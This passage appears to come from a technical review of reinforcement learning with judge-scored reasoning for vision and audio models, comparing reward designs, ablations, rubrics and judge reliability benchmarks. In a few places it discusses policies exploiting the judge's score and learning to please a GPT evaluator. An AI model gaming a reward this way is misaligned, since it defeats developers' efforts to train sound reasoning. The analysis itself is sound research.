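Trust-GRPO also assumes that right answers come with better reasoning, which fails when a model guesses. Suppose two responses to the well question use the echo formula and reach the right range by guessing. Two others time the splash correctly but leave out the sound's return trip, and end up in the wrong range. A good judge might give the first pair 0.2 and the second pair 0.6. The weight would then fall to exp(−0.4), or 0.67, so the judge would lose influence even though its scores were accurate. A judge that worked out the answer and gave high scores to every response that matched it would keep its full weight, but would add almost nothing to an answer check.

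The factor exp(−step/T) makes the thinking reward fade during training. Fan and colleagues reason that the judge is most useful early on, when sound reasoning often leads to a wrong answer and bad reasoning sometimes leads to the right one by chance. They expect the outcome reward to be more reliable later in training. The largest possible thinking reward falls from 0.3 at the start to 0.11 at the end, while the reward for a right answer to a multiple-choice question stays at 1.

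The fade has the wrong effect on a lucky guess, because it increases the guess's advantage as training goes on. If the four responses to the well question in the first section had their made-up process scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the sound derivation would get an advantage of +1.16 at the start of training and the lucky guess +0.82. By the end, the two would be closer, at +1.06 and +0.93.

When all the answers in a group are right, fading the thinking reward has no effect. Only that reward differs between the responses, and GRPO's normalization cancels any constant multiplier. For example, if one chain scores 0.7 and the other three score 0.9, the lower-scoring chain gets an advantage of −1.73 on both the first and last training steps, even though the judge is supposed to matter less by the end.

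### What the judge added to SophiaVL-R1

The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the full method, plain GRPO, and versions of the method with some parts removed. All start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | ChartQA | MMBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no judge | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 65.6 |
| Judge, no trust weight or fading | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 65.0 |
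| Judge with fading only | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 65.2 |
| Full method, untrained judge | 68.4 | 47.9 | 57.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 65.7 |
| Full method | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 66.7 |

Simply adding the judge's score to the outcome reward made the model worse than plain GRPO on five of these six benchmarks, though it did better on a seventh, MME, which uses a different scale. With fading, the model overtook plain GRPO on five of the six, and the trust weight added another 0.7 to 1.7 points on each. The researchers suggest that without these safeguards the model exploited the judge's score too much. They did not publish a version with the trust weight but no fading, so the weight's effect on its own is unknown.

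They also tried measuring trust by having the judge score each response three times and giving the judge less weight if its scores varied. This reached 69.1% on MathVista, 2.2 points below the full method, and took more computation. A version in which the thinking reward faded linearly reached 70.2%. Many of these differences are small for benchmarks of this size (the MathVista split used here, testmini, has 1,000 questions), but the full method came first in every column.

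The paper also suggests that a holistic score may work better than a process reward model, because SophiaVL-R1 scored 48.8% on MathVerse and a model combined with VisualPRM scored 30.7%. But the two started from different models, and SophiaVL-R1's starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, already scored 44.0%, so most of the gap isn't due to the kind of reward. A fair comparison would train the same model with each kind.

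### Audio-Thinker

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Thinker*, applied the idea to questions about recordings. Their judge, Qwen3-8B-Base, is a text model that receives the policy's reasoning but not the audio, so it can't distinguish a true perceptual claim from a plausible false one. It gives each chain two scores. R_c is 1 if the reasoning is consistent with the answer and 0 otherwise. R_t rates the overall quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1, regardless of whether the answer is correct. The researchers added R_t because, with the consistency reward alone, they still saw models produce reasoning that matched the answer but relied on faulty logic or false information.

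Audio-Thinker also teaches the policy when to reason. A prompt tells the policy to decide whether a question needs reasoning and, if not, to answer directly. The accuracy reward, R_a, depends on that choice:

| Response | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 1 | 0 |
| Answers directly | 2 | −1 |

A direct answer has no chain to judge, so it automatically gets R_c = 1, and its R_t is the average R_t in the batch. With R_f as a reward of 1 for correct formatting, the total is

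R = R_a × (1 + 0.5 × R_c) + 0.5 × R_f + R_t

Suppose the judge gives the well chain a reasoning score of 0.6 and accepts it as consistent because the chosen range appears in the chain. Its answer is right, so it earns 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.6. If the judge gives the correct derivation 0.8, that chain earns 2.8, only slightly more. The chain that gets 340 m from the echo formula and chooses 300–400 m has the wrong answer, so with a reasoning score of 0.6 it earns 0 × 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

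The judge has far more influence in Audio-Thinker than in SophiaVL-R1, where a perfect thinking reward is worth at most 0.3 times as much as a right answer. In Audio-Thinker, a wrong answer with perfect reasoning can receive a reward of 1.5, the same as a right answer with worthless and inconsistent reasoning.

These totals apply at the end of training. Earlier, the researchers adjust R_a to stop the policy from always reasoning or always answering directly. If λ is the share of responses in the batch that reason first, they compute

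g = exp(−λ × (1 − step/T))

A right answer after reasoning then earns g instead of 1, and a wrong one earns −(1 − g) instead of 0. Direct answers get a similar adjustment based on their own share. The adjustment shrinks to zero by the last step.

When R_a is negative, the formula turns the consistency bonus into a penalty. If half the responses reason first at the start of training, g is 0.61 and a wrong answer after reasoning has an R_a of −0.39. If the reasoning is consistent with that answer, the factor of 1.5 lowers this to −0.59. The reward is therefore 0.20 higher when the reasoning contradicts the wrong answer than when it supports it. Wu and colleagues describe the bonus as applying only to right answers, but under the published formula this is true only if wrong answers have an R_a of zero. A contradiction might deserve some credit if the reasoning pointed to the right answer, but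 R_c doesn't show whether it did.

The formula also strongly favors answering directly. At the end of training, a right direct answer earns 3 from the first term and a wrong one loses 1.5, while a right, consistent answer after reasoning earns 1.5 and a wrong one earns nothing. A policy that is right 80% of the time when it reasons would earn the same average reward by answering directly with 60% accuracy. This may suit developers who want short responses, but it leaves some of the trained model's answers with no reasoning for a judge to improve.

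### Gains about the size of the noise

Wu and colleagues trained two audio models on 40,176 questions and added the rewards one at a time. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three benchmarks. MMAU test-mini is the smaller of MMAU's two test sets, and AIR is AIR-Bench's foundation part, which tests basic audio understanding.

| Policy | Training | MMAU test-mini | MMAR | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
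| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 66.3 | 58.2 | 64.9 |
| | GRPO with reasoning | 69.8 | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| | GRPO with adaptive accuracy reward | 71.5 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| | + consistency reward | 72.5 | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| | + reasoning score | 73.7 | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 54.9 | 30.0 | 61.3 |
| | GRPO with reasoning | 65.0 | 50.0 | 64.1 |
| | GRPO with adaptive accuracy reward | 66.9 | 50.7 | 66.4 |
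| | + consistency reward | 67.7 | 50.9 | 66.5 |
| | + reasoning score | 68.0 | 52.0 | 66.8 |

Most of the improvement came before the judge was involved. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the complete method added 7.4 points on MMAU, and the judge's two scores account for 2.2 of them. For Qwen2-Audio, they account for 1.1 of the 13.1 points added.

MMAU test-mini and MMAR each have 1,000 questions, so an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1000), or roughly 1.4 points. On these two benchmarks, all eight gains from adding one of the judge's scores are smaller than that.

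Because the models answered the same questions, a direct comparison can be more precise than this figure suggests. If the reasoning score changed the result on 100 of the MMAU questions, Qwen2.5-Omni's gain of 1.2 points would mean that 56 answers went from wrong to right and 44 from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time.

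On the other hand, accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, because the three benchmarks test the same trained models. There are only four comparisons between training runs, two for each policy. Even if the judge had no effect, four independent comparisons would all show gains by chance about one time in 16. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary when the same training is repeated. Accuracy also fell on some types of question even though the averages rose. When Qwen2-Audio's training included the reasoning score, its accuracy on MMAU's music questions fell from 66.2% to 62.9%, while its accuracy on sound and speech questions improved.

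Wu and colleagues also tested the finished models on MMAU's main test set, which has about 9,000 questions. The standard error there would be only about half a point, so repeating the ablation on that set would measure the judge's contribution much more precisely.

### Better answers without better reasoning

Even a clear gain in accuracy would not show that the reasoning had improved, because the judge's score also gives GRPO a training signal when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. That signal could change the policy's answers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its reasoning. Audio-Thinker's evaluation measures only accuracy. The researchers write that the consistency reward makes reasoning and answers disagree less often, but they don't report the rate of disagreement with or without it.

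They don't report checking the judge against people either. An extended version of the paper (Wu et al., 2025) adds more benchmark results and several prompts, but not the judge's instructions or any comparison of its scores with human ratings. So it is unclear what the judge counted as good reasoning, or whether a person who had heard the recording would agree with its scores.

In related work, *EmotionThinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores answers and reasoning separately while training a model to identify a speaker's emotion and explain it from features such as pitch, stress and speed. The judge, built on a 3-billion-parameter model that can process audio, rates each reasoning chain from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it fits the facts, how well it connects the evidence to the emotion, how complete it is, and how clearly it is written. The training reward combines the four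 ratings and uses the same trust weight as SophiaVL-R1, but reverses the timing. The reasoning reward begins only after the policy reaches a certain accuracy, such as 50%, because the researchers found that noisy rewards destabilized early training.

The reasoning scores in the next table come from a GPT model that used the same four criteria.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
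| Imitating written reasoning | 53.91 | 3.78 |
| GRPO, no judge | 62.91 | 3.45 |
| Full method, untrained judge | 66.67 | 3.36 |
| Trained judge from the start | 62.80 | 3.76 |
| Trained judge, no trust weight | 67.71 | 3.74 |
| Full method | 68.89 | 3.98 |

Using an untrained judge raised accuracy by 3.8 points over plain GRPO but slightly lowered the reasoning score. When the trained judge was active from the start, the reasoning score rose but accuracy did not. Imitation gave the lowest accuracy in the table and the second-highest reasoning score. An accuracy table like Audio-Thinker's would not show these differences between accuracy and reasoning quality.

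The reasoning scores have their own weakness, because GPT-4o wrote the reasoning examples of varying quality used to train the judge. A policy that learned to score well with the judge may therefore also have learned to score well with a GPT evaluator. To check the evaluation, the researchers had four people rate 20 responses from each of five models. EmotionThinker averaged 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for Qwen2.5-Omni, the model it was built from. But the reviewers did not rate a version trained without the judge, and EmotionThinker also had extra training on the sound of speech and on written examples of reasoning. The ratings support the finished model but don't show how much of the improvement came from the judge.

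## Scoring against reference reasoning and checklists

A judge that gives one overall score has little information about what good reasoning on a particular question looks like. Developers can supply this information as a reference chain, which the judge compares with the policy's chain, or as a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a chain either meets or doesn't.

### Comparing a chain with a reference

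*Audio-DeepThinker* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the first method to train an audio model. Language models wrote all the reference chains, for about 69,000 questions. One model wrote a description of each recording. DeepSeek V3.1, a text model, then received the description, the question and the correct answer, and wrote 200 to 600 words explaining why that answer was right. It was instructed to write text that "sounds like analysis, not pre-knowledge".

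A reference written this way can be poor. In one published example, the question is which sound is audible beneath a conversation, and the correct answer is footsteps. The description includes a station concourse, a hum and a metallic clatter, but no footsteps. The reference chain reaches the answer by acknowledging this gap, ruling out the other three options, and inferring that a busy station would have people walking in it. If a policy detected the footsteps in the audio and reported them directly, its reasoning would not resemble this reference much.

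The similarity score is the average of two measures. For the first, a large text model, Qwen3-235B, reads the two chains and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. It is instructed to consider whether the chains follow similar logical paths, cover the same key steps, use the same strategy and go into similar depth. It doesn't receive the recording or the question. For the second, an embedding model turns each chain into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score counts only when the policy's answer is right.

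Training has two stages. The first uses 39,412 questions, mostly about everyday sounds, and rewards correct answers, correct formatting, consistency between chain and answer, and similarity to the reference chain. The second uses 29,483 harder questions and keeps only the answer reward and the text model's half of the similarity score. He and colleagues dropped the cosine half because it penalizes chains that differ superficially from the reference, even when their logic is equally valid. They normalize each reward separately before adding them, as *CORA* does.

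Giving wrong answers a similarity of zero can give a lucky guess a positive advantage from the similarity reward. Suppose that, among the four responses to the well question, the sound derivation has a similarity of 0.9 and the lucky guess, which discusses the same well and the same speed of sound, has 0.5. The two responses with wrong answers get 0, including the one that timed the splash correctly. The average is 0.35, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +0.40 from the similarity reward, on top of its advantage for the right answer.

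### Gains from the similarity reward

The next table uses MMAR to compare reward designs after the first stage. The checklist score comes from the Interspeech challenge's rubrics, which give zero to any response with a wrong answer. The last column shows the average checklist score for responses with right answers, calculated by dividing the checklist score by accuracy.

| Rewards | Accuracy (%) | Checklist score (%) | Checklist score per right answer |
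|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.1 | – | – |
| Answer and format | 70.5 | 49.2 | 0.70 |
| + consistency and Audio-Thinker's quality score | 71.7 | 57.4 | 0.80 |
| + consistency and similarity | 73.1 | 64.3 | 0.88 |

Replacing Audio-Thinker's quality score with a similarity score raised accuracy by 1.4 points, about one standard error on 1,000 questions. The checklist score rose by 6.9 points, mostly because right answers scored higher. He et al. did not test the two halves of the similarity score separately, so it is unclear whether the cosine part helped.

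They did test the two stages separately:

| Training | MMAR accuracy (%) | MMAR checklist score (%) | MMAU test-mini accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | – | 77.8 |
| First stage only | 73.1 | 64.3 | 77.1 |
| Second stage only | 73.4 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| Both stages | 74.0 | 65.3 | 78.5 |

The model trained with both stages scored highest in every column, but it also had more training than either single-stage model. On MMAU, the model did slightly worse after either stage alone than with no training, and the full method gained only 0.7 points. On MMSU, a spoken-language benchmark with 5,000 questions, overall accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.3%, but accuracy on reasoning about tone of voice and similar cues fell from 52.8% to 46.0%.

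The two stages also improved a version of the base model that already wrote out its reasoning, raising its MMAR accuracy from 68.1% to 70.0% and its checklist score from 57.0% to 62.1%.

### Good reasoning that doesn't resemble the reference

A similarity reward assumes that good reasoning resembles the reference, but the well question has a short, correct solution that doesn't. A model can check the ends of the correct range instead of solving for the depth. A stone dropped 200 m would be heard after 7.0 seconds, and one dropped 300 m after 8.7 seconds. The splash came after eight seconds, so the well is between 200 and 300 m deep. This avoids a quadratic equation, but a judge comparing it with the usual derivation would find a different path, different steps and a different strategy.

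The opposite mistake, scoring a flawed chain too high, is also possible. A chain that copies the reference's method but puts the delay at 7.5 seconds still reaches the right range. The judge could detect the conflict with the eight seconds in the reference, but none of its four points covers factual accuracy. The cosine similarity would barely change, since the two texts differ in only a few numbers.

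Removing the cosine in the second stage therefore solves only part of the problem. The remaining judge can recognize the reference's argument in different words, but its instructions still favor responses that make that argument.

### A checklist for each question

A rubric can require only the facts and inferences that any good answer needs, without prescribing a reasoning path. Rubric rewards were already popular for instruction-following tasks when *AutoRubric* (2025) applied them to visual reasoning. *V-Rubrics* (2026) ties some criteria to evidence in the image or to inferences that this evidence permits, and uses others to check whether the response meets the prompt's constraints.

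*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AudioRubrics, a method whose rubric changes during training. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which can process audio, writes the criteria and judges the reasoning chains. Before training, it receives each recording with its question and correct answer and writes five yes-or-no criteria for it. These cover evidence from the recording, elimination of wrong options, clarity, focus, and the use of specialized audio knowledge. Each criterion must refer to something audible in the recording or to a particular wrong option, and none may test whether the final answer is right. Gemini also gives the criteria weights that add up to 1.

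During training, the policy makes eight attempts at a question, and the rubric is then revised in three steps:

1. Gemini reads the attempts and proposes up to three new criteria that separate good reasoning from bad. It then judges every attempt on every criterion, old and new. A new criterion can describe a flaw, in which case a program reverses the verdicts so that 1 is always good.
2. The program drops every criterion on which all the attempts got the same verdict. It keeps at most five of the rest, preferring those that divide the attempts most evenly.
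3. Gemini gives the remaining criteria new weights, which again add up to 1.

An attempt's rubric score, q, is the total weight of the criteria it meets. The full reward is

R = 0.9 × a + 0.1 × f + 0.5 × q + 0.15 × (1 − n/256)

where a is 1 for a right answer, f is 1 for correct formatting and n is the length of the chain in tokens. The last term is there because longer chains tend to meet more criteria. A criterion with a weight of 0.2 is worth 0.1 in reward, so a policy gains by meeting it only if this takes fewer than about 170 extra tokens.

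One question asks whether a recording of footsteps in dry vegetation comes from a field, a wood or one of two watery places. Three of the original criteria, on clarity, focus and terminology, no longer separated the attempts, so the program dropped them. The new criteria were whether a reasoning chain cited acoustic differences between a field and a wood, and whether it used background sounds such as birdsong.

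### One group worked by hand

We can apply the same procedure to the four responses to the well question. The criteria and weights here are made up, and the group is half the usual size. The last criterion describes a flaw, so its verdicts are already reversed.

| Criterion | Sound derivation | Lucky guess | Return trip forgotten | Echo formula, 340 m | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a delay in the recording to estimate depth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | dropped |
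| Times the splash at about eight seconds | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adds the sound's return trip to the stone's fall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Flaw: picks a range that its own calculation rules out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The rubric scores are 1.0, 0, 0.7 and 0.2. If the chains are correctly formatted and equally long, the length term cancels out. The third column of the next table gives the resulting advantages. The last column shows what they would be if the first criterion stayed in the rubric with a weight of 0.4 and the other weights were reduced to compensate.

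| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with first criterion kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 1.50 | +1.42 | +1.29 |
| Lucky guess | 1.00 | +0.42 | +0.65 |
| Return trip forgotten | 0.45 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| Echo formula, 340 m | 0.20 | −1.17 | −1.13 |

The first criterion would add the same amount to every response, so it would cancel out and give the policy no training signal. It would also take weight from the criteria that do separate the responses, which would benefit the lucky guess most.

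Even with the criterion dropped, training still encourages the lucky guess, since a right answer is worth 0.9 and the whole rubric only 0.5.

The program also drops a criterion that every attempt fails. If all the attempts mistimed the splash, the program would drop the criterion about the eight seconds, and the rubric would no longer cover the most important error. Keeping the criterion would not help within that group, because a score of zero for every attempt also cancels out. The model can learn the correct delay from this reward only if at least one attempt gets it right.

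The preference for even splits can work against such an attempt. Among eight attempts, a criterion that only one meets ranks below any that two to six meet. If more than five criteria remain, the program could discard the one that identifies the only correct timing. If only a trivial criterion still separates the attempts, it receives the rubric's entire weight.

Yu and colleagues say the rubric gets harder each time a question returns, because the surviving criteria carry over, but questions can rarely have returned under their published settings. Training ran for 400 steps with a batch size of 8. Even if each of the four processors handled its own batch, training used only 12,800 questions, less than a third of the 40,176 in the set. New criteria did make up a growing share of those in use, from about 35% early on to about 60% at the end, but probably because the policy improved and met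 more of the original criteria, not because criteria accumulated for the same question.

### What each part of AudioRubrics added

The policy was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent as the researchers added each part.

| Training | MMAU test-mini | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| + fixed rubrics | 76.2 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| + changing rubrics | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
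| + length penalty | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

The full method beat plain GRPO by 2.7 to 3.6 points. Fixed rubrics produced the clearest single gain, adding 2.3 points on MMSU, where the standard error is about 0.7. The evidence is weaker for changing the rubrics during training, which added 1.0 point on each of the two smaller benchmarks, within the noise, and lost 0.2 points on MMSU. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the full method beat GRPO by 0.9, 1.0 and 2.2 points.

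The researchers chose the weights for the rubric and the length penalty by comparing results on these same benchmarks, which inflates the final figures a little. But all five rubric weights they tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, beat plain GRPO on all three benchmarks.

Comparisons with other methods are less certain. Yu and colleagues list Audio-Thinker at 73.7% on MMAU test-mini, well below the 78.0% they report for their own method, but He and colleagues list Audio-Thinker at 78.0%. On MMAR, AudioRubrics scores half a point higher than Audio-Thinker, a difference of five questions.

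On MMSU, the trained model improved on the base model mainly in perception, which rose from 42.5% to 52.8%, while reasoning rose from 79.8% to 80.5%. This would be consistent with a judge that checks reasoning chains against the recording. But the paper doesn't give the same breakdown for plain GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rubrics.

The gains might also come from reasoning at all rather than reasoning better. Under plain GRPO, the policy's responses shrank to almost nothing by the end of training. They kept growing with rubrics but no length penalty, and stayed stable with both. So the comparison is between a model that writes out its reasoning and one that has nearly stopped. A version rewarded only for keeping its reasoning at a moderate length would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers didn't train one. They also measured only accuracy, so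 the claim of better reasoning rests on a few examples.

### A weaker judge

When Yu and colleagues replaced Gemini-3.1-Pro with GPT-audio-1.5 as the judge, the trained policy did worse than one trained with plain GRPO. The next table compares the two judges' accuracy on the benchmarks with that of the plain GRPO policy.

| Model | MMAU test-mini (%) | MMAR (%) | MMSU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy after plain GRPO | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
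| GPT-audio-1.5 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 63.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.6 | 77.5 | 82.6 |

GPT-audio-1.5 was about as accurate as the policy on two benchmarks and much more accurate on the third, but its rubrics still did harm. On MMSU's perception questions, it scored 54.8%, while Gemini scored 81.1%. This suggests that a judge needs to be clearly better than the policy, at least at recognizing what is in a recording.

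The researchers blame vague or poorly grounded criteria. But GPT-audio-1.5 both wrote the criteria and judged the chains, so wrong verdicts on good criteria could have had the same effect. Having one model write the criteria and the other apply them would show which task needs the stronger model.

The strong judge also requires more computation, because Gemini has to process each recording twice at every training step, once to judge the eight attempts and once to set the weights.

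### Genesis

*Genesis* (2026) uses a similar reward for questions about images, but its criteria are the same for every question. A judge scores each chain from 0 to 1 on three dimensions:

- logical validity: whether each step follows from what came before
- completeness: how much of a reference chain the response covers
- process consistency: whether neighboring steps avoid contradictions and circular arguments

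The weighted average of these scores is added to smaller and larger rewards for correct formatting and a correct answer, respectively.

Completeness is a similarity reward in the style of Audio-DeepThinker, computed step by step. A program pairs steps of the response with steps of the reference, keeping both in order, to maximize their total similarity. It then averages the similarities over all the reference steps, counting unmatched ones as zero. If a response matches three of a reference's four steps with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, its completeness is 2.6 / 4 = 0.65. A response that makes two of the reference's points in the opposite order can get credit for only one. Extra steps are not penalized and may raise the score by offering more possible matches.

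The judge, Qwen3-32B, is a text model. The definition of logical validity also mentions visual evidence, but the judge's only source for what the image shows is the reference chain. Gemini-3.1-Pro had access to the image when it wrote these references, which should make them more reliable than references based on a description. It also had the correct answer and instructions to reach it.

The 32-billion-parameter model improved greatly on some benchmarks, such as MMMU-Pro, where accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.5%. Very little of this improvement came from the rubric. The next table compares the model with one trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct answers.

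| Benchmark | Answer reward only (%) | With rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 66.42 | 66.47 |
| MathVista | 82.20 | 82.40 |
| MMMU | 75.22 | 75.44 |
| EMMA | 45.23 | 46.48 |
| ZeroBench sub-questions | 28.44 | 29.94 |
| LogicVista | 66.22 | 68.46 |

The rubric does better in all six comparisons, but by less than a quarter of a point in three of them. The larger differences are on benchmarks that, according to the paper, depend more on intermediate reasoning.

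The researchers also found that training the model to imitate reference chains before reinforcement learning made it worse at mathematics. They suggest that imitation kept the model too close to the references to find other valid derivations. The completeness score also encourages the model to follow the references, because it rewards covering them, but the rewards for correct answers and valid logic work against this.

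### Credit for individual steps

AudioRubrics and Genesis both reduce a detailed rubric to one number per response, so a wrong step in a good response gets the same reward as the correct steps around it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a step's correctness differs from the final answer's in text-only mathematics. In a sample of 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

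The judge names the step each criterion applies to, and only the tokens of that step receive the reward or penalty. The program normalizes these step rewards separately from the answer reward. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 3.6 points higher than with an earlier method that gives the whole response one rubric score. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

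For the well question, this would let a judge penalize the false delay and the echo formula without penalizing the other steps. But when a criterion is about a missing step, such as the sound's return trip, it is unclear which step it should apply to.

### Training and testing on the same kind of reference

Audio-DeepThinker's checklist score might have risen without any improvement in its reasoning. Its training rewarded similarity to reference chains, and the challenge's criteria also come from reference chains. Ma and colleagues had a language model turn a human-written solution to each question into five criteria, so a policy trained to write like a reference might meet more of them.

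The training did not use the test's own references, which came from people and concerned different recordings. The training references came from DeepSeek, but they resemble the test's in form. They state the key evidence, connect it to the answer and rule out other options, and a policy that learns to do this will mention more of the things a checklist might include. A sound but brief chain will miss some of them. The model trained only on answers and format may have lost points this way, especially if its chains became shorter, as chains did under plain GRPO in AudioRubrics.

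The criteria can also be specific to one solution method. In the well problem, the last criterion requires a chain to combine the equations for the fall and the sound and solve for the depth. The solution that checks the ends of the range never solves for the depth, so a strict judge would fail it on that criterion.

Two results suggest that circularity isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy on MMAR also rose, and the answer check doesn't use a reference chain. The challenge's runner-up matched Audio-DeepThinker's average of 0.88 per right answer without any training. It used a model that already wrote out its reasoning and adjusted how strongly that model attended to the audio. If training on similarity gave a large unfair advantage, Audio-DeepThinker should have scored higher per right answer. A simpler reading is that the similarity reward taught a model that usually answered directly to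 write chains as full as those of an existing reasoning model.

A fairer test would be to write a second set of criteria from a different valid solution to each question and see whether the gain remains. People could also compare reasoning chains from the two training methods, without knowing which method produced each chain, and check them against the recording. The published results for AudioRubrics and Genesis measure only accuracy, which avoids the problem but can't show that the reasoning improved.

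## How reliable the judges are on images

A developer who trains a model on a judge's scores needs the judge to find the faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. It also helps if the judge can name the fault and if its scores match how often it is right. Researchers have tested all three abilities on images, with results ranging from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. Much of the difference comes from how they built the tests.

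### Counting the errors a judge finds

Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge because most steps are correct. If 90 of 100 steps are correct, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate but finds no errors. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. For correct steps, this judge has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. Its F1 for incorrect steps is 0, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.47. The table compares it with a judge that looks for errors.

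| Judge | Accuracy | F1, correct steps | F1, incorrect steps | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all 100 steps | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Finds 6 of the 10 errors, wrongly flags 9 correct steps | 87% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues built to test judges such as their own VisualPRM, uses this measure (multiplied by 100). It contains 2,866 solutions to questions from five image benchmarks: MathVerse, MathVision, DynaMath, WeMath and MMMU. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models wrote the solutions. Thirteen people with university degrees labeled all 26,950 steps, marking 16,585 as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral because they added nothing to the reasoning. The scoring leaves out the neutral steps.

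The annotators saw the image and the correct answer. They marked every error in a solution, not just the first as in earlier benchmarks, because newer models sometimes correct their own mistakes. They finished in three days, at about 690 steps per person per day. That is more than one a minute, so some labels are probably wrong, although the researchers reviewed about a tenth of the solutions and sent faulty batches back.

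On these steps, a judge that marked every step correct would have a macro-F1 of 41, and one that guessed at random would get about 48. Most of the open models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 scored close to that. InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.0, with an F1 of 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for incorrect ones. If those two figures cover all the steps pooled together, the model flagged about 14% of the incorrect steps and 13% of the correct ones, so a flag gave almost no indication of whether a step was wrong. Larger models did better. GPT-4o scored 60.3, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 60.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 62.3. VisualPRM, which has only 8 billion parameters but was trained for the task, scored 62.0.

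Later judges have reached the high sixties, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.13 and VRPRM, the judge that writes an assessment first, at 69.18. A judge that missed 30% of the incorrect steps and wrongly flagged 30% of the correct ones would still score about 68. In the average solution, it would wrongly flag between one and two correct steps.

### Scores that only look comparable

The same model can get different scores in different papers. Wang and colleagues report 57.9 for GPT-4o mini and 60.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while *Grounding the Score* reports 53.57 and 57.19. Both papers use macro-F1, so the difference presumably comes from the prompts or from how the five sources are combined. A gap of three or four points between judges from different papers may therefore come entirely from the evaluation setup.

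The score for BayesianPRM, the judge introduced in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, is even harder to interpret. The paper gives macro-F1 for each of the five sources but describes the overall score of 62.23 as micro-F1 over all the steps. With two classes, micro-F1 normally equals accuracy, and a judge that approved every step would have an accuracy of 68. The micro-F1 label may be a mistake, because the average of the five macro-F1 scores, weighted by the number of solutions, is 61.8. The paper also counts a step as approved only if its score is above 0.8, and another cut-off could change the result. The 2.44-point lead over a standard process reward model is more informative than the score itself, since both judges used the same base model and cut-off.

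The benchmark's labels also don't record what kind of error a step contains. *Grounding the Score* finds that misreading the image is the most common kind, but an overall macro-F1 can't show whether judges miss those errors more often than logical errors.

### Naming the fault

*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell what went wrong in a chain of reasoning. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a chain with exactly one error, which led to a wrong answer. The error was one of four kinds: misreading the image, misunderstanding the question, applying the wrong background knowledge, or faulty reasoning. Twenty experts spent 23 days checking 10,000 of these chains in three rounds. They discarded any whose error was mislabeled or could belong to more than one category. After a further quality check, 1,997 remained.

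In one task, the researchers told the model that the chain contained an error and asked which kind. In the other, the model could also answer "no error". In both tasks, it got credit only for naming the right kind of error. These are the results for 8 of the 12 models.

| Model | Told there is an error (%) | May answer "no error" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.65 | 61.39 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 64.80 | 54.58 |
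| GPT-5.2 | 64.30 | 58.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.04 | 55.18 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.19 | 51.63 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 58.19 | 39.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 43.01 | 36.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.46 | 18.13 |

Human experts scored between 76% and 90% on the first task. The newest of the models date from early 2026, so current models may have narrowed the gap with the experts.

Errors of background knowledge make up 44% of the set, so a model that always gave that answer would score 44% on both tasks. The 23% from random guessing is therefore too low a baseline. Three of the twelve models scored below 44% on the first task, and five did on the second.

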